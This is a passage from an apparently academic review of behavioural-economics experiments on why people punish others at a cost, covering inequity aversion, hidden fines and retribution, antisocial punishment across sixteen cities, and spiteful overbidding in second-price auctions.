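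Wording also affects how often responders refuse offers. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and others in which responders turned down more offers when refusing was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff". The payoffs were the same under both wordings, so envy alone should have produced the same number of refusals.

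Measures of $\beta$ also have problems. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by List in which dictators had $10, recipients had $5, and about 70% of dictators gave something. When List also allowed dictators to take a dollar, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. A fixed dislike of being ahead can't explain why adding the option to take reduced giving.

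The correlation of −0.03 is therefore between sharing with someone who has done nothing and rejecting offers from someone who may have been unfair. It helps show whether generous people retaliate less, since a rejection made in anger is retaliation. It is weaker evidence about whether envy and guilt are related, because the rejections reflect anger as well as envy. Levine's proposed test, in which people can refuse an unequal split that nobody offered them, would measure envy without anger.

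Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, deal with the problem by estimating people's concern for payoffs and their reciprocity in the same model. They found three types of people, none of them purely selfish, and the types were stable over time. All three types put more weight on the other person's payoff when ahead than when behind. One type put a negative weight on it when behind and otherwise behaved selfishly, which in Fehr and Schmidt's terms means a positive $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ of about zero. These people would keep everything in a dictator game but might pay to reduce the payoff of someone richer, even if that person had not wronged them.

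Bruhin and colleagues report that separate estimates for each person predicted new choices only slightly better than the three types did. So the lack of a single taste for equality doesn't mean that everyone has a unique combination of weights.

### People who like being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people enjoy having more than others, which a negative $\beta$ would describe. They ruled out negative values because such people would hardly affect the outcomes of the games in their paper. In the ultimatum game, for example, a proposer who enjoys being ahead and knows the lowest offer the responder will accept makes that offer, just as a selfish proposer does.

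Blanco and colleagues' dictator game could detect a negative $\beta$ but not measure it. Six of the 61 people chose £20 for themselves and nothing for the other person over £20 each. They would have received £20 either way, so they may have been careless or indifferent. Blanco and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero for these six people, and $\alpha$ to zero for the nine who accepted every offer, some of whom may have been glad to see the proposer do well. Setting these weights to zero removes the extremes of a scale from altruism to spite, which makes a negative correlation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ harder to find.

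To measure a negative $\beta$, an experimenter has to let people give up some of their own payoff to increase their lead. Hilbig and colleagues let participants who were already ahead give up 15 points to reduce a stranger's total by 35. That widens the gap by 20, so only someone with a $\beta$ below −0.75 would choose it.

Money burning is another such test, because the players start with equal amounts. If a player pays 1 to destroy 3 of her partner's money and the partner burns nothing, she ends up 2 ahead, so she gains only if her $\beta$ is below −0.5. Disliking being behind, however strongly, gives her a reason to burn the money only if she expects her partner to burn hers.

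## What people who punish are trying to achieve

Generous and selfish people punish about equally often, but they may do it for different reasons. Some motives for punishing are also motives for giving. People who want everyone to end up with the same amount have a reason to help the poor as well as fine the rich, but a desire to hit back gives no particular reason to help anyone. A single fine can serve several motives, so experimenters design games in which fines can't serve one of them, then measure how much people still punish.

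### Fines that the target never discovers

A person can't learn a lesson from a fine he doesn't know about. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, used this fact to test for retribution, the wish to make a wrongdoer worse off because of what he did. When the punisher is also the victim, retribution is the same as negative reciprocity.

In one experiment, 111 men in Zurich played the punisher in 54 trust games, with different partners in each game. The punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 francs to a trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a whole number from 2 to 6, and the trustee could send back 0%, 25% or 50%. In some games the trustee decided what to return to the punisher while a computer decided what the bystander got, and in others these roles were reversed. The punisher could therefore be either a victim or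 a third party, with three players present in both cases. The punisher then received another 5 francs, which he could spend on fines. Each franc he spent imposed a fine of 2 francs.

In the "open" games, the trustee got a letter telling him whether the punisher had fined him. In the "hidden" games he got no letter, and he couldn't tell from his payment whether he had been fined because he didn't know the multiplier. For example, if both players entrust their money, the multiplier is 4 and the trustee returns nothing, he has 40 francs. A fine of 10 leaves him with 30, the same amount he would have with a multiplier of 3 and no fine. The punishers had to pass a quiz on the difference between the open and hidden games.

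The table shows how strongly the trustee's return affected punishment, measured by Cohen's d. A value of 0.5 usually counts as a medium effect and 0.8 as a large one.

| | Open fines | Hidden fines |
|---|---|---|
| Victims: whether they punished | 1.08 | 0.61 |
| Victims: how much they spent | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Third parties: whether they punished | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Third parties: how much they spent | 0.70 | 0.47 |

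Punishers distinguished between fair and unfair trustees even when the trustee would not find out about the punishment, though the evidence is borderline for the amount that third parties spent. They punished more when the trustee would find out. Deterrence could explain this, but people who want revenge might also enjoy knowing that their target will find out.

A hidden fine could still come from spite or from a dislike of being behind, so Crockett and colleagues added games in which a computer decided both returns. Anyone who cared only about the payoffs would have punished just as much in these games as in the others. Victims imposed larger hidden fines when the trustee had decided what to return (d = 0.63), especially if he returned nothing. Third parties did so only if he returned nothing. Victims spent more than third parties on secretly fining a trustee who had chosen to return nothing,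 but not significantly more when the computer had chosen. This suggests that being the victim strengthens the wish for retribution.

The punishers rarely admitted to this motive. On a five-point scale, they gave deterrence an average rating of 3.1 and retribution 1.8. Men who said they wanted to deter people did spend more on open fines than on hidden ones (a correlation of 0.42), but ratings of retribution were almost uncorrelated with hidden fines (0.02). Judging by the significance tests, these correlations cover only about 45 of the 111 men, presumably those who had punished someone.

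Some philosophers suggest that hidden fines may instead come from a habit of protecting one's reputation, which persists when nobody is watching (*Does suffering suffice?*). The experiment can't exclude this, because people with a habit of punishing offenders would also not punish a trustee whose return the computer had chosen. The experiment does show that many people punish when they have no prospect of deterring the target, but they could still have acquired the disposition because punishment usually does deter.

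Third parties may also punish out of self-interest. Krasnow et al. (2016) found that people who don't know how someone would treat them infer this from how he treats others, and that these inferences predict how they punish him. When they know how he treats them, they base their punishment on that instead. People who fine a cheat on a stranger's behalf may therefore be trying to avoid being cheated themselves.

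### A chance to complain

Punishment can also be a way of telling someone that he has behaved badly. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, found that responders in the ultimatum game rejected fewer unfair offers when they could send the proposer a message about their feelings. So in the standard game, which doesn't allow messages, some responders who reject an offer are giving up money to express their displeasure.

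People apparently punish partly to let the offender know how they feel. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, players punished less when they could tell their partners how they felt, but not when they could only express their feelings privately. If they had been punishing to vent, private expression would have reduced punishment too. Communicating feelings had a fairly small effect in the first experiment, so most of the punishment must have had some other purpose.

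Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested how much people care about being understood. They first asked 194 people to imagine a partner who had left them 85% of the work for the same pay. The participants could cut his $1 bonus and choose what, if anything, to tell him. 87% cut the bonus, and 63% of those who did chose a message saying that he had been unfair. Among those who took the whole dollar, 72% explained why, but 23% told him nothing. One person who told him nothing wrote that he didn't deserve an explanation.

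In addition to studying imagined revenge, which requires no sacrifice, Molnar and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,959 participants. People who would otherwise have punished harshly were willing to punish less if they could then tell the offender why. A wish to improve the offender's future behaviour could not explain this preference.

Molnar and colleagues found very little evidence of pure retribution, which seems to contradict Crockett and colleagues, but the two groups define retribution differently. For Molnar and colleagues, it means wanting the offender to suffer, and a fine he never learns about doesn't make him suffer. Crockett and colleagues count a secret fine as retribution if the punisher imposes it because of what the offender chose to do. Both results could be right if people want an offender to have less and to know why, but don't much care how bad he feels.

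Some responders refuse unfair offers even in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps his share either way. In three studies of that game, 30 to 40% of responders turned down unfair offers, about half the rate in the ultimatum game. A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 gets nothing, while the proposer still gets 8. Refusing widens the gap between them from 6 to 8, so no amount of envy would lead her to refuse.

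Responders refused just as often in a private version, where the proposer never learned of the refusal, so they can't have been sending him a message either. Most likely, they felt insulted and didn't want the money. If the same people also reject offers in the ultimatum game, up to half of the rejections there may have involved no wish to hurt the proposer.

### Who ends up ahead

Experimenters often use a 1:1 ratio to rule out levelling, but Dawes, Fowler and colleagues, in *Egalitarian motives in humans*, point out that this works only in pairs. In the earlier worked example, three contributors had 24 points each and the free rider had 44. If one contributor pays 5 at 1:1, she has 19 and he has 39. He is still 20 ahead of her but now only 15 ahead of the other two, and the spread of the four payoffs, measured by their standard deviation, falls from 8.7 to 7.5. Someone who wants the whole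 group to be more equal could therefore have a reason to pay.

In *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, Raihani and McAuliffe (2012) paired players and gave one the chance to steal from the other. The starting amounts determined who would be richer after a theft. Victims punished thieves who ended up richer than them, but a theft that left the two equal, or the victim still ahead, did not increase punishment. According to Live Science's *We Punish Out of a Desire for Fairness, Not Revenge*, the study had 560 participants, so at most 280 could have been victims.

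Bone and Raihani repeated the test with 4,912 Americans, half of whom could punish, in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*. The thief always took 20 cents. Some victims could fine him three cents for each cent they paid, and others could fine him one cent for each cent. The table shows how many victims fined him.

| What the partner did | Punished at 1:3 | Punished at 1:1 |
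|---|---|---|
| Stole nothing | 4% | 3% |
| Stole, but did not end up ahead | 19% | 6% |
| Stole and ended up ahead | 34% | 10% |

At 1:3, the theft itself raised punishment by 15 percentage points, and falling behind the thief raised it by another 15. The larger sample made it possible to detect a response to theft that the earlier experiment had missed. When the thief was ahead, punishers most often chose the fine that would make their payoffs exactly equal. They did so about as often when it cost more, as far as the game allowed. When the thief wasn't ahead, those who punished tended to choose the harshest fine, which is more like revenge.

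The much lower figures at 1:1 could mean that the people who stop paying wanted levelling, or that they wanted revenge and found it too expensive. Taking 15 cents from a thief costs 5 cents at 1:3 and 15 cents at 1:1, and even a vengeful person might decide that it isn't worth 15. The people who still pay at 1:1 show that levelling isn't the only motive.

Other two-player experiments give more weight to revenge. Deutchman, Bračič and colleagues state the conclusion of their preregistered experiment with 2,426 Americans in their title, *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion* (2021). But Deutchman (2020), in *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, stresses that unfairness can also lead people to punish. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, found that people did not reliably punish a player who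 had created inequality without causing anyone a loss. Inequality seemed to matter mainly once someone had suffered a loss.

### Inequality that nobody caused

Dawes and colleagues designed an experiment with no offence to punish. They put 120 Californian students in groups of four, and a computer gave each student a random income. Students could then pay one unit to reduce or increase another player's income by three. They played five rounds and never met the same person twice. Offering both options reduced the risk that students would reduce others' incomes just because the experimenters seemed to expect it.

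Although nobody had done anything wrong, 68% of the students took money from someone at least once, and 28% did so at least five times. 74% gave money at least once. Most of the taking (71%) was from people with above-average incomes, and most of the giving (62%) was to people with below-average incomes. Students who were 10 units above the rest of their group received an average of 8.9 negative tokens, each of which removed three units, while those at least 10 units below received an average of 1.6.

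The lowest earners spent almost twice as much on taking as the highest earners did, which is consistent with either envy or a wish for equality. Some of the taking doesn't fit either motive very well. For example, below-average earners sent negative tokens to other below-average earners 12% of the time.

If people also punish free riders to level incomes, the people who take from the rich in this game should be the ones who fine low contributors in a public goods game. Johnson, Dawes and colleagues (2009), in *The role of egalitarian motives in altruistic punishment*, had the same people play both games. They added random amounts to the payoffs in the public goods game, so that contributing little and being rich were no longer perfectly correlated. For each person, they estimated how steeply fines rose with the target's income in the first game and with the target's shortfall in contributions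 in the public goods game.

A one-unit increase in a person's sensitivity to income went with a half-unit increase in sensitivity to contributions (95% interval 0.13 to 0.97). The analysis controlled for a general tendency to reduce other people's incomes, so the relation didn't arise just because some people liked fining everyone. When Johnson and colleagues measured the target's income relative to the punisher's own instead of the group's, the relation was no longer significant. This suggests that a wish for equality in the group motivates some punishment of free riders, and that envy alone does not explain it. But the interval is wide, and if the relation is modest, other motives would explain much of the punishment.

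### Twelve decisions by 2,010 people

*Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* combines several of these designs to find out which motives are most common. Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani recruited representative samples of 1,014 people in the UK and 996 in the US, who each played six one-shot games online. In five of them, the participant started with 70p and another player could steal 20p from her. In the sixth, she started with £1 and watched a player who could steal from another. In every game, she could pay 10p to impose a fine, which removed 30p from the target except in game D.

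The payoffs in the table are in pence, with the participant's first and the thief's second. In game F, the third figure is the victim's.

| Game | What is different about it | After a theft | After a theft and a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The thief is still poorer | 50, 30 | 40, 0 |
| B | The theft makes them equal | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
| C | As B, but a computer decides whether to steal | 50, 50 | 40, 20 |
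| D | As B, but the fine is 1:1 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
| E | The thief ends up richer | 50, 70 | 40, 40 |
| F | The thief robs someone else | 100, 90, 50 | 90, 60, 50 |

For each of the six games, participants decided what to do if the other player stole and what to do if he didn't, making twelve decisions in all. Each motive predicts a different pattern of decisions. For example, someone who wants to avoid being behind should punish only the thief in game E, whereas an egalitarian should also punish the thief in game F. Claessens and colleagues defined nine strategies in this way and counted the people whose twelve decisions exactly matched one of them.

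| Strategy | Whom it punishes | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 42.0% | 44.9% |
| Avoid being behind | The thief in E | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Egalitarian | Thieves in E and F | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Deterrent | Thieves in A, B, D and E | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Norm-enforcing | Thieves in A, B, D, E and F | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Revenge | Thieves in A to E | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Get ahead | Thieves in B and C | 0.2% | 0% |
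| Competitive | Everyone except in D | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Antisocial | Only those who did not steal | 0% | 0% |
| None of these | Some other pattern | 42.2% | 39.0% |

The largest group never punished anyone, partly because of the cost. In that group, 72% said they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free. Among those who did punish and matched a strategy, 265 people followed one of the two levelling strategies, and 50 followed a deterrent, norm-enforcing or revenge strategy.

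That ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because a strategy that calls for many fines is harder to match exactly. Suppose people have only a 70% chance of paying for each fine their strategy calls for. Someone who wants to avoid being behind has to pay for one fine and matches her strategy 70% of the time, whereas someone who wants revenge has to pay for five and matches hers only 17% of the time. On that assumption, the levelling strategies would outnumber the other three by less than two to one, and many people who wanted revenge would be among the roughly 40% who fitted none of the strategies.

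Claessens and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that includes all participants and allows for a 5% chance of error in each decision. Never punishing was still the most likely strategy, followed by the egalitarian one, but the norm-enforcing and get-ahead strategies now came next and avoiding being behind no longer stood out. The finding that many punishers care about equality therefore holds without exact matching, although the order of the other motives changes.

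The strategy labelled "revenge" requires people to punish even when a computer decided on the theft. Someone who punishes only deliberate thieves counts as "deterrent", although she has nobody to deter in a one-shot game, and Crockett and colleagues regard this behaviour as retribution. The two strategies are equally rare, so relabelling would not change the overall result, but the table can't show how many people wanted revenge and how many wanted to deter.

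The third-party game is a bigger problem because it was the only game with an outside victim and also produced the largest inequality, a gap of 40p between thief and victim. People who punished there might have been defending a stranger or reducing the gap. One common pattern, punishing only the thief in this game, matched none of the nine strategies. When Claessens and colleagues added it to the model, support for the egalitarian strategy weakened and support for the strategy of avoiding being behind grew.

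The stakes were also small, and 38% of participants doubted that their decisions would affect anyone else's money. One-shot games give people no chance to change a thief's behaviour. In daily life people meet each other again, so they may well punish for that purpose more often than these games suggest.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how many situations each participant saw. Bone and Raihani compared people who each faced a single situation, and found that theft and falling behind had about equal effects on punishment. In Claessens and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw all six games, so participants could compare a thief who ended up ahead with one who didn't, and may have saved their money to punish the richer thief. Someone who would have fined the poorer thief if she had seen only that game would then look like a leveller.

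The amount of inequality and its source matter too. Only income distinguished the players in Dawes and colleagues' experiment, and some incomes were far above the average, so students who wanted to use their tokens had little else to base their choices on. A theft gives people another reason to punish, which may make a small gap in payoffs seem less important. This would explain why people level random incomes, while Marczyk found that they don't reliably punish inequality that cost nobody anything.

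Experiments also differ in the alternatives to punishment they offer. A responder who can only accept or reject an offer has to reject it to complain, get even or keep her self-respect. If she can also send a message, she can satisfy some of these motives without giving up money. The share of punishment due to each motive therefore depends partly on the rules and will differ between settings.

Across these designs, people clearly punish to retaliate, since they fine deliberate offenders in secret and sometimes punish thieves who are no richer than they are. Many also want to reduce inequality. The evidence for deterrence as a separate motive is weaker, because a preference for fines that the target knows about could also come from wanting to be understood.

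### What generous people want from punishment

The wish for equality is the motive most likely to connect punishing with giving. In Dawes and colleagues' experiment, students who said they would feel annoyed or angry at a much richer player spent 26% more than the others on reducing high incomes and 70% more on raising low ones. Resentment was associated with both harm and generosity, although some students may have reported stronger feelings and spent more on everything.

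Claessens and colleagues measured generosity separately, with 15 choices about dividing money with a stranger. Participants who gave more weight to the stranger's payoff were more likely never to punish, but also more likely to follow the egalitarian strategy. Those who gave it less weight were more likely to punish without a consistent pattern. The associations were small to medium, and the researchers had not predicted them.

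These two tendencies push the correlation between giving and punishing in opposite directions, so it could be close to zero even though generosity affects how people punish. The correlation should then depend on whether the offender is richer or poorer than the others. Generous egalitarians have a reason to fine a free rider who is the richest person in the group, but also a reason to leave an offender alone if he is poorer than his victim, as in game A. In that case, generous people should punish less than others do.

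## Punishment of people who contribute

In some places, people playing public goods games fine contributors as harshly as free riders. Anger at free riding doesn't explain the fines on contributors. Neither does envy or a wish for equality, since a player who contributes more than the others ends the round with less money than they do, before any fines.

Herrmann and colleagues ran their public goods game with undergraduates in 16 cities. The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment and gives each city's average contribution out of 20.

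| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
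| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The cities differed only slightly in how much students fined people who had contributed less than they had, but widely in how much they fined people who had contributed as much or more (antisocial punishment). The more antisocial punishment in a city, the less its students contributed when they could punish each other (a rank correlation of −0.90). Punishment raised contributions by at least 5 tokens in the eight cities at the top of the table, but made little difference in Dnipropetrovsk, Riyadh, Athens and Muscat.

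In the rounds without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston and twice as much as students in Melbourne. The order of the cities in the table has almost no relation to these contributions (a rank correlation of about 0.1), so the students who fined contributors were not from stingier cities. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus*, likewise report that American and Romanian students cooperated about equally in games without punishment, but that the Romanians often fined contributors when they could.

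Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where they have less confidence in the police and the courts. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people who trust the law disapprove of revenge. The experiment recorded thousands of decisions, but both measures describe countries and it covered only 15, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Sylwester and colleagues add that antisocial punishment is more common in poorer and more hierarchical societies, which makes it hard to tell which of these differences matters. Gintis linked low levels of antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that China is an exception.

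### Retaliation

Some free riders may be retaliating against contributors they suspect of having fined them. In all but one of the cities, students who lost more points in one round tended to spend more on antisocial punishment in the next, though the relation was clearly significant in only seven.

Retaliation for earlier fines can't explain fines in the first round, when nobody has lost any points yet. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, reanalysed that round. In Boston, the odds that a student fined someone were 56 times higher if the other person had contributed less than the student had. In Riyadh they were about twice as high, and in Minsk and Muscat they were no higher. Rand and Nowak conclude that antisocial punishment was as common as the punishment of free riders in five cities, including Riyadh. That goes a little too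 far, since they only failed to find a significant difference.

Some punishment of contributors may be retaliation in advance. Everyone decides whether to punish at the same time, so a low contributor who expects to lose points has no reason to wait. People also seem to know how much punishment to expect. In single-round games, Russians punished contributors more than Swiss participants did, and according to Sylwester and colleagues, people in both countries accurately predicted the level of antisocial punishment.

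### Dislike of do-gooders

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that low contributors may resent people who make them look bad. Americans in an experiment by Parks and Stone voted to expel group members who contributed a lot and took little, as well as the most selfish ones. In most of the 16 cities, however, antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose. It should have risen if this kind of resentment explained most antisocial punishment.

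People who fine contributors seem to want to reduce their earnings. If they only wanted higher contributions, they should also be willing to ask for them. But when players in an experiment by Masclet and colleagues could send reprimands that didn't reduce anyone's earnings, they reprimanded free riders and not contributors. Some fines may still be meant to raise contributions. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, note that the lowest contributor sometimes fines the second lowest, apparently to make him contribute more while continuing to free ride.

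### Competition for rank

Sylwester and colleagues argue that antisocial punishment is aggression in a competition for status. If so, the punishment should disappear when a fine no longer improves the punisher's position.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that antisocial punishment disappeared among Swiss participants when the fee for punishing equalled the fine, but Egas and Riedl found that it still made up about 20% of all punishment at that ratio. It made up 28% when one point removed three, and 13% when the punisher paid three points to remove one. In that last case the punisher loses more than the target, so status can't be the whole explanation. Punishers in Herrmann and colleagues' games couldn't earn a reputation for toughness either, because nobody knew who had fined whom.

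In Rand and Nowak's model, people can cooperate, defect, or be "loners", who stay out of the public goods game for a fixed payoff. These strategies compete, and more successful ones spread. Without punishment, defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors, and cooperators replace loners, so no strategy stays dominant.

Suppose two cooperators meet three loners, who stay out of the game and get 1 each. The cooperators each contribute 1, the total is tripled, and they split it, so each gets back 3 for a net gain of 2. If each loner then pays 0.3 per cooperator to fine them 1 each, and nobody keeps the fines, each loner ends up with 0.4 and each cooperator with −1. Fining cooperators therefore protects the loners from being replaced.

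Under the usual restriction that only cooperators can punish and only defectors can be punished, an average of 87% of Rand and Nowak's population cooperated. When they let anyone punish anyone, the average fell to 34%, the same as without punishment.

The result depends on the option to stay out of the game. Herrmann and colleagues' games had no such option, and without it the model never favours cooperation over defection. Rand and Nowak therefore have to assume that people in the laboratory act on instincts that evolved in a different game. In the main version of the model, defectors also almost never fine other defectors, whereas many of Weber and colleagues' free riders fined people who had contributed less than the free riders themselves.

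### Hostility to outsiders

Bryson and colleagues think people hold back their aggression towards their own group. On this account, students in different cities differ in whether they treat an anonymous stranger as a member of their group or as a possible rival. Herrmann and colleagues did find more antisocial punishment in collectivist societies, where people rely more on close-knit networks.

Experiments that vary group membership suggest that rivalry between groups affects the punishment of contributors more than membership itself does. Among Swiss army platoons, belonging to a different platoon did not increase antisocial punishment. When the experimenters made the platoons compete, punishment fell mostly on the other platoon, on cooperators as well as free riders. In a Japanese experiment, players rarely fined contributors, whether from their own group or another. Nobody seems to have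 tested whether students in a city like Athens or Muscat would stop fining contributors if told that the other players belonged to their own circle.

### Confusion

Players who misunderstood the game might assign points at random, and the result would look much like the first round in Minsk and Muscat. Bryson and colleagues reply that participants had to pass a test on how their own and others' choices affected everyone's earnings. It is therefore unlikely that many misunderstood the payoffs, though some may still have chosen carelessly.

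Some people punish contributors consistently, which carelessness doesn't easily explain. Ones and Putterman grouped together players who had fined contributors, without telling them, and these players kept fining contributors until the final rounds. Some punishment that looks random may also be deliberate. Over half the participants in Muscat, Athens, Samara and Riyadh fined both people who had contributed less than they had and people who had contributed at least as much, as someone who simply wanted to hurt her rivals would do.

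### When most people cooperate

If people punish whatever is unusual, defectors should punish cooperators more when cooperation is rare. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two online experiments with 544 and 495 participants. After some practice, each participant played 25 prisoner's dilemma games, each with a new partner. The partners were computer programs that cooperated 60% of the time for some participants and 40% for others, and participants knew beforehand whether most partners would cooperate or defect. After each game, participants could spend up to 3 points to remove ten times as many from their partner.

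Philippsen and colleagues separated antisocial punishment from a general tendency to punish. They estimated the general tendency, $b$, from fines that participants imposed after both players had cooperated. If $A$ is the probability that a defector punishes a partner specifically for cooperating, the chance that he punishes one at all is

$$A + (1-A)\,b$$

With $b = 0.05$ and $A = 0.10$, for example, he punishes 14.5% of the time.

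In both experiments, $A$ was higher when most partners cooperated, contrary to the conformity explanation. Philippsen and colleagues suggest that defecting is more embarrassing when cooperation is the norm, so defectors resent cooperators more. The effect was small, however, and cooperators punished defectors far more often than defectors punished cooperators throughout.

Another explanation is that different people defected. In the first experiment, participants defected in 30% of games when most partners cooperated and in 44% when most defected. Suppose that committed defectors account for the 30% and fine a fifth of the cooperators they meet, while the additional 14 percentage points come from people who defect only because others do and never fine a cooperator. Defectors would then fine 20% of the cooperators they meet when most partners cooperate and about 14% when most defect, even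 though nobody's willingness to punish had changed.

Either way, the result is compatible with the negative correlation across cities. As Philippsen and colleagues point out, antisocial punishment may cause low cooperation. A student who expects a fine whatever she does has little reason to contribute more. In the 16 cities, contributions were unrelated to antisocial punishment until fines became possible, which supports this reading. In the first round with punishment, contributions were already lower in cities where contributors were later fined more, which fits the evidence that people know what to expect. Even within a city, groups whose average antisocial punishment was one point higher contributed about 1.3 tokens less.

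Herrmann and colleagues classify a fine as antisocial if the person fined contributed as much as the punisher, whereas Philippsen and colleagues treat a fine between two cooperators as part of the general tendency to punish. In Philippsen and colleagues' second experiment, that tendency was stronger when most partners defected, in the same direction as the pattern across cities.

### Antisocial fines and antisocial punishers

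Some researchers classify punishers as "antisocial" by how generous the punishers themselves are instead of by how their targets behaved. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2017), 170 people played a third-party punishment game, and 88 of them fined a dictator at least once. Zhao and colleagues called 13 of the 88 antisocial punishers because they had given away 30% or less when they were dictators themselves. A player who keeps everything and then fines another selfish dictator is antisocial in this sense, even though the target behaved badly.

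The two uses refer to different people. About 14% of the 170, or roughly 24 people, fined a dictator who had split the money equally. At most 13 of them were antisocial punishers in Zhao and colleagues' sense, so at least ten people who had given away 40% or more also fined someone who had shared equally. Claessens and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which an antisocial punisher fines only people who did not steal, and nobody in their samples met it.

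Herrmann and colleagues' data suggest that people who contribute little are more likely to punish contributors. According to Rand and Nowak, the relation holds in the first round and within cities. But their measure exaggerates it, because someone who contributed nothing can punish everyone antisocially, whereas someone who contributed 20 can do so only to others who contributed 20.

Rand and Nowak's online experiment avoids this problem. Its 196 participants first chose between a public goods game and a fixed 50 cents. They then played a compulsory game and said how much they would pay to fine someone at each possible level of contribution. Those who had taken the 50 cents spent more on fining full contributors. They may have taken it because they were pessimistic about other people rather than selfish, since they would have earned only 40 cents in the game if nobody contributed.

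### What this means for the three views

Strong reciprocity can explain why people fine free riders but not why they fine contributors. The theory allows for other types of people, but Rand and Nowak's model shows that the benefits of punishment can depend heavily on leaving those types out. Zhao and colleagues' study is more favourable to the theory, finding that people who gave more as dictators also spent more on third-party punishment, with a correlation of 0.32 (95% interval roughly 0.18 to 0.45). This is the strongest evidence so far that generous people punish more. However, the same people also spent more on fining dictators who had split equally and on compensating recipients who had already received half. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect a general readiness to spend points.

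The view that giving and punishing are separate dispositions fits the comparison between cities better. Students in Boston and Muscat contributed similar amounts when they couldn't punish, yet used punishment very differently. An observer could not have predicted from their contributions whom they would fine.

The evidence that low contributors fine contributors more supports the view that spite is the low end of altruism. A fixed negative weight on others' payoffs would also lead people to fine everyone alike, as in the first round in Minsk and Muscat. But people with such a weight would contribute nothing unless they expected to profit from it later, and students in both cities contributed about half of their tokens when nobody could punish. They may have done so to encourage others to contribute, since the groups stayed together for ten rounds. A fairer test of spite would use strangers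 who meet once and measure giving separately from unprovoked harm.

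## Spite in auctions, contests and money-burning games

People in laboratory auctions tend to bid more than they would if they cared only about money, and spite is one explanation. If it is correct, overbidding measures how much people will pay to harm a stranger who wants the same object but hasn't treated them unfairly.

### Bidding to raise a rival's price

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder should bid what the object is worth to her, because bidding higher affects her payoff only when it makes her pay more than that. But the highest losing bid sets the winner's price, so a losing bidder can make the winner pay more by raising her own bid.

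Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, worked out how people bid when they dislike a rival's gain. A bidder who values the object at $v$ and wins it at price $p$ gets $v - p$. If a rival who values it at $v'$ wins at price $p'$, the bidder's utility is $-s(v' - p')$, where $s$ is how much she minds each unit of the rival's gain. On the scale from altruism to spite, her weight on the rival's payoff is $-s$.

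Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and both follow the same rule $\beta(v)$, under which people with higher values bid more. A bidder with value $v$ could instead make the bid that the rule gives for some other value $t$. She would then win against rivals with values below $t$, and her expected utility would be

$$\int_0^t (v - \beta(u))\,du \;-\; s\int_t^1 (u - \beta(t))\,du$$

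The rule is an equilibrium only if she can't do better than choosing $t = v$. Setting the derivative with respect to $t$ to zero at that point gives

$$(1+s)(v - \beta(v)) + s(1-v)\,\beta'(v) = 0$$

and a straight line solves this equation:

$$\beta(v) = \frac{s + (1+s)v}{1+2s}$$

Morgan and colleagues report this formula. A selfish bidder ($s = 0$) bids her value, while a bidder with $s = 0.5$ and a value of 0.4 bids 0.55. At the weight of −0.22 that Levine estimated for a normal person, a bidder with the same value would bid 0.49.

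She stops at 0.55 because the expected gain from bidding another 0.01 would equal the expected loss. There is a 60% chance that the rival has a higher value and pays the extra 0.01, which is worth 0.003 to her on average. There is also a 1.3% chance that she outbids a rival who would otherwise have narrowly won. She then pays 0.15 more than the object is worth to her and misses the pleasure of seeing him overpay instead, a total loss of 0.225, or 0.003 on average.

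Overbidding is therefore a form of costly harm. If a bidder bids 0.55 instead of 0.4 against a rival who follows the same rule, her average earnings fall from 0.015 to zero and his fall from 0.16 to 0.09. In effect, she pays a fee of 0.015 to impose a fine of 0.07 on him, a ratio of nearly 1:5. She overbids by less as her value rises, because a bidder with a high value usually wins and so seldom sets the price someone else pays.

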